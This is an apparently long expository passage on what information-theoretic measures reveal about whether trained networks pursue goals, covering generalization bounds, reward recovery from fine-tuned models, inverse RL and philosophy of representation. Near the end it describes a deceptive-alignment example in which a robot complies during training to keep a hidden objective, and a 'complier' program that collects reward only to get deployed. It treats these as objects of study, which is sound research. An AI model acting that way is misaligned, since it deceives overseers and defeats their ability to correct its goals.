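Learning theorists usually mean something else when they discuss information in a network's parameters, or weights. They ask how much the parameters reveal about the particular examples in the training data. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, use this quantity to limit *overfitting*, which is the gap between a system's performance on its training examples and on new ones from the same source. If S is a set of n training examples and W is the learned parameters, the average gap is at most

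√(2σ² I(S; W)/n),

where σ reflects how widely the errors can vary and the information is in nats. For answers that are simply right or wrong, σ is at most 1/2, and the limit becomes √(I(S; W)/2n).

The 26-byte update can hold at most 208 bits, or 144 nats, about its 7,500 training problems. That is too little to memorize all the answers, so high accuracy on those problems is good evidence of ability. The trained model's average accuracy on new problems should be within about 10 percentage points of its accuracy on the training problems. This calculation assumes that the starting model, Qwen, was independent of the training problems. If Qwen saw some of them in pretraining, the 10-point limit no longer applies.

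Less information is better in this formula, as long as the system performs well. A program that ignores its training examples has no information about them and no gap, but it hasn't learned anything. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes that the mutual information can be infinite when both the data and the parameters are continuous and the data determine the parameters exactly, in which case the formula puts no limit on the gap.

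Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, avoid this problem by counting the bits needed to write down a compressed update. They train an ordinary adapter for a 4-billion-parameter model. They then train a tiny adapter to imitate the result and round each of its numbers to one of five values. The tiny adapter keeps 84–97% of the original's accuracy. With 95% confidence, its accuracy on new problems is no more than 6–11 percentage points below its measured accuracy, and is 9–51 points above that of the model before training. The ranges cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

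This guarantee depends on the length of the update and how well it performs, but not on how training found it, so the reward in the guarantee can differ from the reward used in training. For the database queries, Zhu and colleagues deducted a point during training for queries the database couldn't read, whereas the guarantee covers only the share of correct results. The length of the update therefore limits how much the parameters could store about the training reward, but it doesn't show that they stored any. The guarantee also stops holding if the new problems come from a different source, unless researchers have correct answers for problems of the new kind.

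### How much a network can memorize

The parameters of a pretrained network can store much more information than rewards provide. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity by training small language models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them, and their entropy is known exactly. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits it would take to write down the strings with the trained model's help than without it. As they added more strings, this saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

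At that rate, a network with a billion parameters could memorize 450 megabytes, which is 3,600 times the 125 kilobytes that a million evenly balanced pass/fail rewards can provide. The rate depends on the experiment, though. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and a different family of networks, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Its estimates reflect what the networks stored in those runs, and they might be able to hold more.

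These measurements also weaken one of Ord's checks on his estimates. He supposed that GPT-4 had about a trillion parameters and trained on about ten trillion tokens. At roughly 30 bits per parameter, he calculated that it could store 3 bits per token, in line with his estimate of what pretraining provides. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store only about 0.4 bits per token. That is still thousands of times the 0.0001 bits per token that he allows for reinforcement learning on long problems. However, the capacity estimates come from networks with fewer than 7 million parameters, so applying them to GPT-4 is a large extrapolation.

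With ordinary text, a model can also save bits by learning patterns. If its training data include the value of 2¹⁰⁰, it may later produce the number because it memorized the digits or because it can multiply. Morris and colleagues call information about the particular dataset *unintended memorization* and information about the process that generated the data *generalization*. To separate them, they use a second, larger model to represent the general patterns, and count as memorization only the bits that the first model saves beyond those the larger model saves. In their experiments, models memorized text until they reached capacity, after which memorization decreased and they relied more on general patterns.

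Neither kind of information is about the pretraining objective. Developers train a model to predict the next token whatever the text is, so the parameters provide 0 bits about that objective. The same is true of the maze program whose engineer was always going to reward left turns. A network can therefore absorb gigabytes of information while being trained on an objective without any of it being about that objective.

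Rewards for mathematics raise the same difficulty. If everyone knew from the start that correct answers would pass, the scores provide no information about the grading rule. They show only which answers are correct, which is informative only to someone who can't work that out. The 320,000 bits in Schulman's calculation are therefore a ceiling on the total information about several things, including the answer key, the grader's quirks and the rule itself, and the calculation doesn't divide that total among them.

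A network could have complete information about its reward function and still have little about what its designer wanted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures the mutual information between the designer's true reward function and the proxy that the agent receives. If the designer can convey the true function only through a message of k bits, the proxy carries at most k bits about it, and so does a network that learns about the designer's wishes only from the proxy. The paper argues that safe behaviour would require impractically many of these bits. A pretrained language model can also draw on its training text, in which people have written a great deal about what they want.

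## What can be read from a finished policy about its reward

The ceiling on reward bits limits what training can put into a policy. How much an observer can learn about the reward from the policy also depends on what the observer already knows, especially about how the policy's actions affect the world. Without that knowledge, the observer may learn nothing about the reward, even from a policy that maximizes it.

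### A perfect policy in an unknown building

A hypothetical robot is in a building with ten rooms, each with four buttons. Pressing a button moves the robot to another room or leaves it where it is, with probabilities that depend on the room and the button. The full list of these probabilities, called the wiring, is the robot's environment. Each room gives a reward between 0 and 1, and at least two rooms give different rewards. A policy assigns one button to each room, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies.

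Suppose an observer knows the rewards, considers all possible wirings equally likely, and is then told which policy is best. Harwood and colleagues proved that the observer learns exactly n log₂ m bits about the wiring. For n = 10 rooms and m = 4 buttons, that is 10 × 2 = 20 bits.

The proof first shows that almost every wiring has exactly one best policy. The difference between two policies' total rewards is a smooth (strictly, analytic) function of the probabilities in the wiring, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. It can't be zero everywhere, because the two policies press different buttons in at least one room. Their total rewards differ in a wiring where one of those buttons always leads to the most rewarding room and every other button in the building leads to a random room.

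For any two policies, A and B, we can swap the wiring of the two buttons they press in every room where they press different ones. B then moves through the rewired building with the same probabilities as A had in the original building, so it earns the same reward. Every other policy also has a counterpart that does equally well in the rewired building, so if A was the best policy before the swap, B is the best after it. The swap only reorders the probabilities in the list, and repeating it restores the original wiring, so it doesn't change any volumes. A and B are therefore best in equal volumes of wirings.

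The same argument works for any pair of policies, so each of the 1,048,576 policies is best in the same share of wirings. Learning which one is best narrows the possibilities by a factor of 2²⁰, which amounts to 20 bits of information. The theorem covers rewards that the robot adds up over a fixed number of steps, discounts over time or averages indefinitely. It doesn't cover goals that depend on the buttons themselves, such as pressing them in a certain order, because B's journey might then count differently from A's. It also assumes that the robot always knows which room it is in, has no memory, never acts at random and makes no mistakes.

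*How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, an informal explainer, describes a mouse that chews through yellow boxes and ignores blue ones. Anyone who knows that the mouse always finds the cheese can infer that the cheese is in the yellow boxes. The explainer presents it as a reasonable conjecture that the mouse also contains this information in some form. The observer's inference also requires knowing beforehand that the mouse is after cheese.

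### No bits about the reward

Now suppose the observer knows neither the wiring nor the rewards. Harwood and colleagues don't discuss this case, but a corollary of their proof settles it. The swap works for any reward function that isn't constant. Whatever the robot's reward function R, each policy Π therefore has the same probability of being best, 1/mⁿ, provided that the wiring doesn't depend on the reward. Learning the reward leaves the uncertainty about the policy unchanged, so

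I(R; Π) = H(Π) − H(Π | R) = n log₂ m − n log₂ m = 0.

The observer who sees only the policy learns nothing about the reward.

A vending machine has two unlabelled buttons, one for tea and one for coffee. A stranger who knows which is which presses the left button and gets her favourite drink. An onlooker who considers both arrangements of the buttons equally likely learns nothing about her taste from the press. If the onlooker knows that the left button gives tea but has no idea which drink she prefers, the onlooker learns 1 bit about her taste. An onlooker who knows her taste but not the arrangement learns 1 bit about which button gives which drink.

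The robot's 20 bits divide up in a similar way. The wiring X and the reward together determine the best policy, so

I(X; Π) + I(R; Π | X) = n log₂ m.

Someone who knows the wiring can therefore learn up to 20 bits about the reward from the policy. Each bit they learn is one bit less that someone who knows neither the reward nor the wiring can learn from the policy about the wiring.

The result of zero depends on the observer having no reason to expect one button to do something different from another, and it applies only to the list of button presses. Someone who followed the robot around would see where the buttons led and could soon guess which rooms it favoured. Observers of real organisms and programs usually know a lot about what their actions do. Still, the robot may plan every move to maximize its reward while its policy alone carries no information about that reward, whereas a mere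 habit in the eight-armed maze carried 3 bits.

### Reading the reward of a fine-tuned model

With a language model, the observer knows what the actions do. The model's action is to write an answer, and the reward depends only on the prompt and the answer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to give answers numerical scores that predict people's choices. They then fine-tune the language model to raise this score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

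Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from this objective. For a single prompt, the training should maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β D(π‖π_ref),

where y is a possible answer, r(y) its reward, π the fine-tuned model's distribution over answers, and π_ref the distribution of the reference model, from which training starts. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and the divergence is in nats.

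To find the best distribution, consider the candidate

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

Substituting this expression for r(y) into the objective gives β ln Z − β D(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. The formula for π* has the same form as the equation for the aphids. The reference model's probabilities are the starting frequencies, e^(r/β) is the fitness, and Z is the average fitness.

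An observer who has both models and knows β can therefore calculate each answer's reward up to the constant β ln Z. This constant is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the observer compares two of them.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the first answer earns 0.2 more reward than the second, and β is 0.1. Fine-tuning multiplies the odds by e^(0.2/0.1) = e², or about 7.4, so the probabilities move from 50/50 to 88/12. An observer can take the logarithm of the new odds, which is 2, and multiply it by 0.1 to recover the gap of 0.2 exactly. Rewards of 5.2 and 5 would have produced the same policy as rewards of 0.2 and 0, so the observer can recover only the gap.

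Recovering the reward exactly requires a perfectly trained model. Real training stops before the optimum, and a finite list of rewards could not determine the odds to unlimited precision anyway.

Rafailov and colleagues, who describe the language model in their subtitle as "secretly a reward model", use the formula to train it without first building a separate scorer. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), or 55% for a gap of 0.2. They write the gap in terms of π and π_ref, then adjust π to fit people's recorded choices.

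### What the recovered reward describes

The calculation doesn't support the idea that the model stores a reward and consults it when writing, though that subtitle might suggest this. The calculation relies on facts about β and π_ref that the observer supplies. The finished model gives the two answers with probabilities of 88% and 12%, but observers who made different assumptions about β and π_ref would recover different rewards from it.

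| Assumed β | Assumed probabilities before fine-tuning | Recovered advantage of the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50/50 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 50/50 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 88/12 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 98/2 | −0.19 |

An observer who made the last set of assumptions would conclude that training had discouraged the model's usual answer. None of these observers needs to look inside the model or know how it produces its answers.

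The calculation also works when there was never a reward. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on Shakespeare's plays so that it imitates him. If we define r(y) as β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), then Z equals 1 and the imitator is the model that maximizes this reward with the usual penalty. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that every language model defines an implicit reward in this way. Finding such a reward therefore isn't evidence that a particular model has a goal.

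*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) makes a related complaint, that defining goals purely by behaviour reduces an agent's computation to carrying out the policy that defines the goal or re-expressing that policy in another form. The implicit reward is a clear case of re-expression, since it is the logarithm of the policy's probabilities minus the logarithm of the reference model's.

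Razin and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a model's implicit reward ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, but the model didn't generate correct answers. The task used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of routes to favour the one that was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new networks, the implicit reward ranked the correct route above the incorrect one 99.3% of the time. When they asked the model to produce Hamiltonian cycles, it generated none, even for the networks in its training data.

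This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much a probability has changed, not on how large it is. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a correct route from one in a billion to about seven in a billion and leaves an incorrect route's probability unchanged. At β = 0.1, the correct route's implicit reward is then 0.2 higher than the incorrect route's, though the model will still almost never write the correct route. Even if the model's answers never contain a Hamiltonian cycle, perhaps because it lacks the ability to find one, an observer can still recover an accurate reward for Hamiltonian cycles from it.

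The implicit reward can also differ from the training reward on answers not included in training. Razin and colleagues find that it relies heavily on the particular words in an answer. Raising the implicit reward of one answer may not change the reward of a paraphrase, or may even lower it. In their tests, the implicit reward usually generalized worse to paraphrased or translated answers than a reward model with a separate scoring component, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or programming.

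The formula is still useful for investigating what training rewarded. To detect specification gaming, *IR³* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its baseline and trains a separate network to represent a reward that would explain the difference. *IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can produce the same policy and says its method doesn't need to recover the exact one used in training. An auditor could use such a reconstruction to discover that training had favoured flattery, for example, without settling whether the model aims to flatter.

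### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Answering a single prompt is a simple case because the episode ends once the model has answered. When actions have later consequences, more rewards fit the same behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward from behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain possible even if the observer has unlimited data and knows the environment perfectly.

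If a policy always takes the best action, you can't tell from its behavior how much better that action is. The maze program would turn left every time whether left earned 1 and right earned 0, or left earned 100 and right earned −5. The fine-tuned language model was more informative because it still gave the worse answer 12% of the time, and that percentage depends on the difference in reward between the two answers.

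For the same reason, Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons can provide more information than perfect ones. An infallible judge always prefers the better answer, whether the gap in reward is 0.2 or 2. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers it 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and 88% of the time when it is 2. But the observer has to know how the judge's mistakes depend on the gap, and real people's mistakes may not follow the model.

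Some ambiguity remains even when the size of the reward affects behaviour. Suppose the robot's building has an exit at the end of a hallway, and the robot earns 1 point for leaving. Under another scheme, it earns 0.6 points for entering the hallway and 0.4 for leaving the building, but loses the 0.6 if it turns back. If we ignore discounting, every route from the rooms to the exit earns 1 point under both schemes, so the robot has no reason to behave differently. An observer can't tell from its behaviour whether it earns points for entering the hallway or only for leaving the building.

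In general, this change to the reward, known as *potential shaping*, adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ can assign any number to each state, except that it must be zero where an episode ends. In the example, Φ is 0.6 in the hallway and zero elsewhere. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that, in a standard model of sequential choice, this is essentially the only ambiguity left.

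Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on where an action leads, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose a button leads to the kitchen half the time and to the garage half the time. Pressing it might earn 1 point wherever it leads, or 2 points for the kitchen and none for the garage. Both rewards average 1 point, so the robot presses the button equally often under either. If an electrician rewires the button so that it always leads to the garage, pressing it earns 1 point under the first reward and nothing under the second.

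They prove that the problem is general. For any action whose effects change, the rewards that fit the old behaviour can imply any value. This is a serious limitation for an observer who wants to know whether a system pursues an objective, because pursuit depends on how choices change when circumstances do. Watching the robot in several differently wired buildings would rule out many of the candidate rewards.

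Researchers who infer rewards from language models face the same difficulty. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that infinitely many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and that earlier attempts to reconstruct the rewards behind fine-tuned models have this problem. It reports that its own method, which explicitly incorporates failures instead of treating all pairs of answers alike, gives sharper reconstructions.

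### Maximizers, minimizers and habits

Watching an agent in more environments helps only if the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know this. They describe an agent as a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, so without assumptions about the planner the observer can't rule out any reward.

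A chess player who wants to win and always chooses the best move for winning makes the same moves as one who wants to lose and always chooses the worst move for losing, so watching more games can't distinguish them. In general, replacing a reward R with −R, and a planner that maximizes reward with one that minimizes it, leaves the policy unchanged. A third player might make the same moves with no preference about the result, having memorized a move for every position.

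The simplest explanation of a policy need not reveal its reward, if simplicity is measured by program length (Kolmogorov complexity), as Armstrong and Mindermann do. Any planner and reward that explain a policy can be used to compute it, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. The memorizing player's explanation is almost as simple as the policy, since it only adds a short instruction to follow the policy whatever the reward. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so the explanation that the player wants to lose is about as simple as the explanation that the player wants to win.

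They also argue that a reasonable account of a human being, which separates what the person wants from the mistakes the person makes, is more complex than these degenerate explanations, because it has to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. This part of the argument is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. The memorizing explanation also implies a verdict on every supposed mistake, which is that it isn't a mistake, so a detailed verdict doesn't necessarily require a longer program. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

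Armstrong and Mindermann mainly consider machines that try to help people by inferring what they want. Whatever such a machine does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward consistent with the person's behaviour. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about rationality or preferences that can't be learned from behaviour. People often agree about what others want, so they presumably share such assumptions.

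Reversed signs matter less to someone who only wants to predict what an agent will bring about. Both chess players choose whichever move is most likely to win, so by the working definition both in effect pursue winning. The memorizing player resembles the maze program with a fixed habit, and an observer can't identify it while the reward stays the same.

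## Why mutual information does not settle what a system pursues

A friend who always lies about the result of a coin toss provides as much information as one who always tells the truth. Anyone who knows her habit can reverse each call and learn the full bit. The formula for mutual information in terms of joint probabilities shows why:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Here p(x, y) is the probability that X has the value x and Y has the value y. The formula contains only probabilities, so swapping the names "heads" and "tails" in one of the variables doesn't change the result. Neither does any other reversible recoding, which gives every outcome its own new name.

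Mutual information doesn't change when a quantity is reversibly recoded. Harwood and colleagues rely on a property of this kind in their theorem about policies, because the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its units. Switching from metres to centimetres raises the entropy of a length by log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, although nobody has become less certain of the length. However, a reversible recoding can also turn a program that approaches a reward into one that avoids it, without changing the mutual information.

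### Four programs with one bit each

Suppose the engineer tosses a fair coin to decide which turn in the maze earns the reward. She might end up with any of four programs:

- The *habit program* has a bias toward the turn that earned the reward and stores nothing else about it.
- The *planner* stores the location of the reward and chooses its turn in order to collect it.
- The *avoider* also stores the location, but chooses its turn in order to stay away from the reward.
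- The *complier* stores the location and collects the reward for another purpose. It aims to control a warehouse robot, and it has worked out that the engineer will install only a program that collects the reward.

You can tell which turn earned the reward by inspecting any of these programs, so each program carries 1 bit about it. Each program's turns also carry 1 bit. The avoider's turns are the others' turns with left and right swapped, like the lying friend's calls.

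A cruder statistic, such as the share of runs that end at the reward, would identify the avoider, which never reaches it. But no statistic that compares only turns and rewards can distinguish between the habit program, the planner and the complier, because all three make the same turns.

Ordinary training makes rewarded turns more likely, so it wouldn't produce the avoider. The avoider would have to learn the location in some other way, perhaps from a notice, or change its behaviour after training. An observer who knows how the engineer trained her program could therefore rule out the avoider, but couldn't do so from a count of bits alone. The observer still couldn't rule out the complier, because it earns as much reward as the planner.

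More bits wouldn't help, since even the 3 bits in the eight-armed maze could belong to a mere habit.

### Pursuing a reward without storing its location

A system can also pursue something it stores no information about. Suppose the engineer finishes a fifth program before she tosses the coin. This program reads a notice at the entrance to the maze that identifies the rewarded arm, then goes to that arm. Its parameters are the same however the coin lands, so they carry 0 bits about which turn earns the reward. Yet the program collects the reward on every run, even if the engineer moves the reward and updates the notice.

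The robot's policy in the unknown building also carried no information about its reward, but only because the observer didn't know what the buttons did. In the maze case, the observer can know everything about the maze except where the reward is, and the program has no information about the reward's location until it reads the notice.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, separate the information that a system has at the start from the information that it acquires as it goes along. A bird that has hidden food in a forest and remembers the places has stored information. A bacterium that senses the direction of food as it swims acquires its information on the way. To measure what a system acquires in one step, they use *transfer entropy*,

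I(Xₜ₊₁; Yₜ | Xₜ),

where X is the state of the system and Y the state of its environment. It is the number of bits that the environment's present state provides about the system's next state, for someone who already knows the system's present state. For the program that reads the notice, it is 1 bit at the moment of reading.

The language model that Arghal and colleagues had navigate grids worked like this program. It read the goal's position from its prompt, so its parameters didn't need to contain that position.

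### How many bits a goal requires

The notice-reading program may still carry information about its more general goal. If the engineer was equally likely to write a program that seeks the reward, avoids it, looks for the exit or stays where it is, the finished program carries 2 bits of information about which she chose.

Two bits is very little information, but it can be enough to set the program's goal if the program is already able to pursue it. Similarly, a car's navigation system may need gigabytes for its maps and route-finding software, but a driver needs only 20 bits to pick one of 1,048,576 addresses. In general, choosing among 2ᵏ equally likely goals that a system can already represent and act on takes k bits, however complicated the goals are. If the goals aren't equally likely, one with prior probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a goal that the system would have had a quarter of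 the time anyway takes only 2.

The low limit on how much information rewards can add to a network therefore doesn't prevent them from giving it an elaborate goal. A pretrained language model has been trained on descriptions of an enormous number of projects and can at least write plans for many of them. The 13-parameter update to Qwen could hold 208 bits, enough to label far more goals than anyone could list, so a lack of room isn't the obstacle. But a label has no effect unless the network has some way of turning it into pursuit of the goal, and training might not find the right label even if one exists.

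A count can also show that there is too little room. Suppose a developer picks one of 2ᵏ equally likely goals, and training sets the system's goal to that one. Suppose too that the system doesn't look its goal up when it runs. Its parameters W then determine its goal G, so someone who could read them perfectly would have no uncertainty left about G, and

I(G; W) = H(G) − H(G | W) = k − 0 = k.

The system must contain k bits of information about which goal the developer chose, but that information can take any form. If the initial network was the same regardless of the goal, the information must have come from training.

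Training doesn't have to be perfect for a similar result to hold. If the system ends up with the wrong goal in a fraction ε of cases, Fano's inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, says that its parameters carry at least

k − H(ε) − ε log₂(2ᵏ − 1)

bits about the choice, where H(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. With 1,024 possible goals and a failure rate of 10%, the minimum is about 8.5 bits instead of 10.

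An update of b bits has only 2ᵇ possible settings, so it can be right for at most 2ᵇ of the 2ᵏ goals. An 8-bit update that has to select one of 1,024 goals can succeed at most a quarter of the time. An auditor who knows the size of an update can therefore sometimes rule out the claim that training reliably installed a particular goal. Finding enough bits doesn't establish the claim, though, because the avoider has the 1 bit it would need to seek the rewarded arm and uses it to avoid that arm.

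### Shopping lists and inventories

The planner and the avoider may store the same record of where the reward is, but the rest of each program uses that record differently. A definition of a goal therefore has to refer to how a system uses a state as well as the information the state carries.

*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) begins with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries can be a shopping list of what to buy or an inventory of what the shopper has bought. If the contents of the bag don't match a shopping list, the shopper should change the contents, but if they don't match an inventory, someone should correct the list. The two lists can contain the same words, and therefore the same bits.

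Millikan calls the shopping list *directive* and the inventory *descriptive*. A representation is directive if its function is to guide its user in bringing about the situation it represents, as a blueprint guides a builder. It is descriptive if that situation must already hold for the user to do its job in the normal way. My belief that there is an umbrella in the closet helps me stay dry only if there is one. The planner's stored location is descriptive, and some other state must be directive and make the program go to the reward. The avoider could have the same descriptive state with a different directive one.

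Millikan uses "function" to mean, roughly, whatever things of a certain type have done that explains why they keep being reproduced. They may fail to perform that function most of the time. The eyeblink reflex usually doesn't protect the eye from anything, and most desires may go unfulfilled, including the desire to square the circle. A state can therefore be a goal in her sense even if the system never achieves it.

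Training keeps the changes that raise the reward, so raising the reward helps explain why the resulting states are there. Millikan's example of a hen calling her chicks to food suggests that, even so, this definition does not make every trained program pursue its reward. The call has survived because it gets chicks fed, and presumably because fed chicks are more likely to grow up and breed, but on Millikan's account it directs them to come and eat. Training could likewise have kept the maze program's bias because it earned reward, even if the bias directs the program only to turn left.

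The hen's call is also descriptive, since it works properly only if there is food. Millikan calls representations that both describe and direct *pushmi-pullyu*, after the two-headed animal in *Doctor Dolittle*. She thinks they are more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directives because they lead straight to action, without any need to combine a fact with an aim. The habit program's bias, if it represents anything, is probably of this kind. Artiga objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that adding Millikan's claim to the core of theories like hers implies that all representations both describe and direct. If he is right, these theories need another way to distinguish knowing where a reward is from wanting it.

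*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, draws a similar distinction between modelling a training objective and adopting it. The paper is about trained programs that search for ways to achieve an objective. Training may change such a program's objective to match the training objective, or the program may learn what the training objective is while still pursuing something else. In one example, a robot on a grid aims to reach corner B on as many of five runs as possible, while its training favours corner A. The first two runs are training runs, and the robot knows that going to B on either of them will change its objective to A, so that it would reach B only once. If it goes to A on both, training leaves its objective alone, and it can go to B on the remaining three runs. The paper associates adopting an objective with information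 that enters through training, and merely modelling it with information that enters through the program's inputs. But according to a footnote, training can also give a program information about an objective without making that objective its own, so showing that the information came from training doesn't show that it is part of the program's goal.

### Reaching the same outcome by different routes

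In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) proposes a more practical test. A state represents what to do only if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. Many states shape behaviour without representing what to do. A motor neuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle more likely to contract when it fires, but Ward considers the neuron a mere trigger. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner, however, might go to the shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time and how much cash they have. The intention explains why they end up with the ingredient in each case.

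The state's contribution must also be specific to the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum keep a person upright, which is necessary for throwing a ball, but they don't represent throwing, because they also contribute to many other actions. The test also considers what the state could do, even if it never does it. The planner in a maze with a single fork might only ever turn left, but it would still qualify if it would take a detour when someone blocked the corridor, whereas the habit program would walk into the obstacle.

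Not everyone accepts that representations have to be flexible. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* calls those who insist on a similar requirement for responses to stimuli "chauvinist" representationalists. This disagreement matters little here because, although an inflexible state might represent something, pursuit requires choices that change with expectations, and the habit program's choices don't change in that way.

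### Why training built the link

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave information a more direct role in explaining behaviour. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) describes and criticizes his theory, in which a state indicates a condition if, under normal circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar, but only when a light is on, and some state of its brain indicates that the light is on. At first this state has nothing to do with pressing the bar, but conditioning links the two because of what the state indicates. According to Dretske, the state then acquires the function of indicating the light and counts as a representation.

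Dretske separates the cause that triggers a process from the cause that set it up. A drop in room temperature triggers a thermostat to turn on the heater, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. That is because someone wired the thermostat to the heater. Dretske thinks that reasons explain behaviour as the wiring does, by explaining why a certain inner state causes a certain movement.

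The habit program's 1 bit of information about the reward is in the link between the inner state that makes it turn left and the turn itself. That state indicates that the program has reached the fork, and would do so whichever turn earned the reward. An observer can work out from the link which turn earned the reward, but no state of the program indicates where the reward is, so the program has nothing to consult about it. The planner's stored location does indicate where the reward is, and it affects the turn for that reason.

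Dretske's definition of desire is more troublesome. Ludwig reports that Dretske identifies a basic desire for a stimulus with the tendency to form links between inner states and movements when the movements produce that stimulus. A rat that learns to press bars for food has this tendency, so it desires food. The maze program also learned to turn left for reward, but on this definition the desire for reward would belong, if to anything, to the program and its training procedure together. The mechanism that forms links is inside the rat, while the program depends on a separate training procedure and no longer has the tendency once the engineer switches that procedure off.

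Ludwig's main objections concern beliefs, and he thinks similar ones apply to desires. If I believe you have insulted me, I might return the insult, hit you, plan your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. A link from one state to one movement can't explain this range. He also points out that we would explain the actions of someone who had existed for exactly five minutes by citing their reasons, even though they would have no history of learning. If this is right, training can explain where a goal came from, but we need to know how a system's states work together now to find out whether it has a goal.

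### Scrambling the information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also leave history out of their definition of *semantic information*, which is the information a system has about its environment that helps keep the system in existence. To identify it, they imagine scrambling the correlation between system and environment and running events forward. If we swap rocks between fields, the rocks last about as long as before. If we move food-hoarding birds to random places in the forest, they can't find the food they have hidden, and more of them die.

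Semantic information, meaning the information that affects a system's survival, can be a tiny part of the system's mutual information with its environment. Suppose a system knows which of two places contains food, and also has 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. Its mutual information with the environment is 1,001 bits, of which only 1 is semantic.

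They also describe a less extreme case, in which an agent stands in the middle of a row of five locations, one of which contains food. The agent knows which one, so it has log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information. It can eat food up to one step away without moving, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. These possibilities have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and their entropy, 1.37 bits, is the agent's semantic information. Scrambling the remaining 0.95 bits would not harm the agent.

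This gets closer to pursuit than mutual information does, because it depends on what the bits do. We can try it on the four maze programs by using the reward collected as the outcome instead of survival. Scrambling then means assigning the trained programs to mazes at random, so that the stored location is wrong half the time. The average reward of the habit program, the planner and the complier falls from 1 to 1/2. The avoider's rises from 0 to 1/2. Its information has a negative value, as in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example of a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. (The *amount* of semantic information has no sign. It is 1 bit for the avoider too, since this bit also affects the outcome.)

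The test therefore singles out the avoider but can't distinguish the other three. A habit can be just as useful as a plan, and information can help a system obtain something it doesn't pursue. Using reward as the outcome also means that an outside scientist assigns the goal, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to. They prefer survival because nearly every goal requires it, but acknowledge that the scientist still has to choose how to measure survival. Their usual measure is how low the system's entropy remains. A system can stay intact without pursuing its own survival, so even a measure of survival that everyone accepted wouldn't show what the system pursues.

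### Dennett and reliable success

If a program collects the reward in every maze, whatever anyone moves or blocks, it may seem pointless to ask whether it *really* pursues the reward. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar view in his 1981 essay *True Believers*, which contrasts two ways of thinking about belief. On the first, whether a person has a belief is an objective internal matter, like whether they have a virus, and observers can make good guesses about it. On the second, it is like whether they have style or talent, and the answer depends partly on what we are interested in. Dennett draws on both, holding that there are objective facts about belief but that we can see them only by treating a system as a rational agent and checking how well this predicts its behaviour.

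In his view, the predictions work because some patterns in human affairs persist despite all sorts of physical variation. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which he says these patterns assert themselves "with great vigor". Someone who has promised to be home for dinner will usually get there, even if the train is late, the bridge is closed or the car won't start. A Martian who could calculate every physical detail but had no concept of beliefs and desires would be astonished that an ordinary person could predict this.

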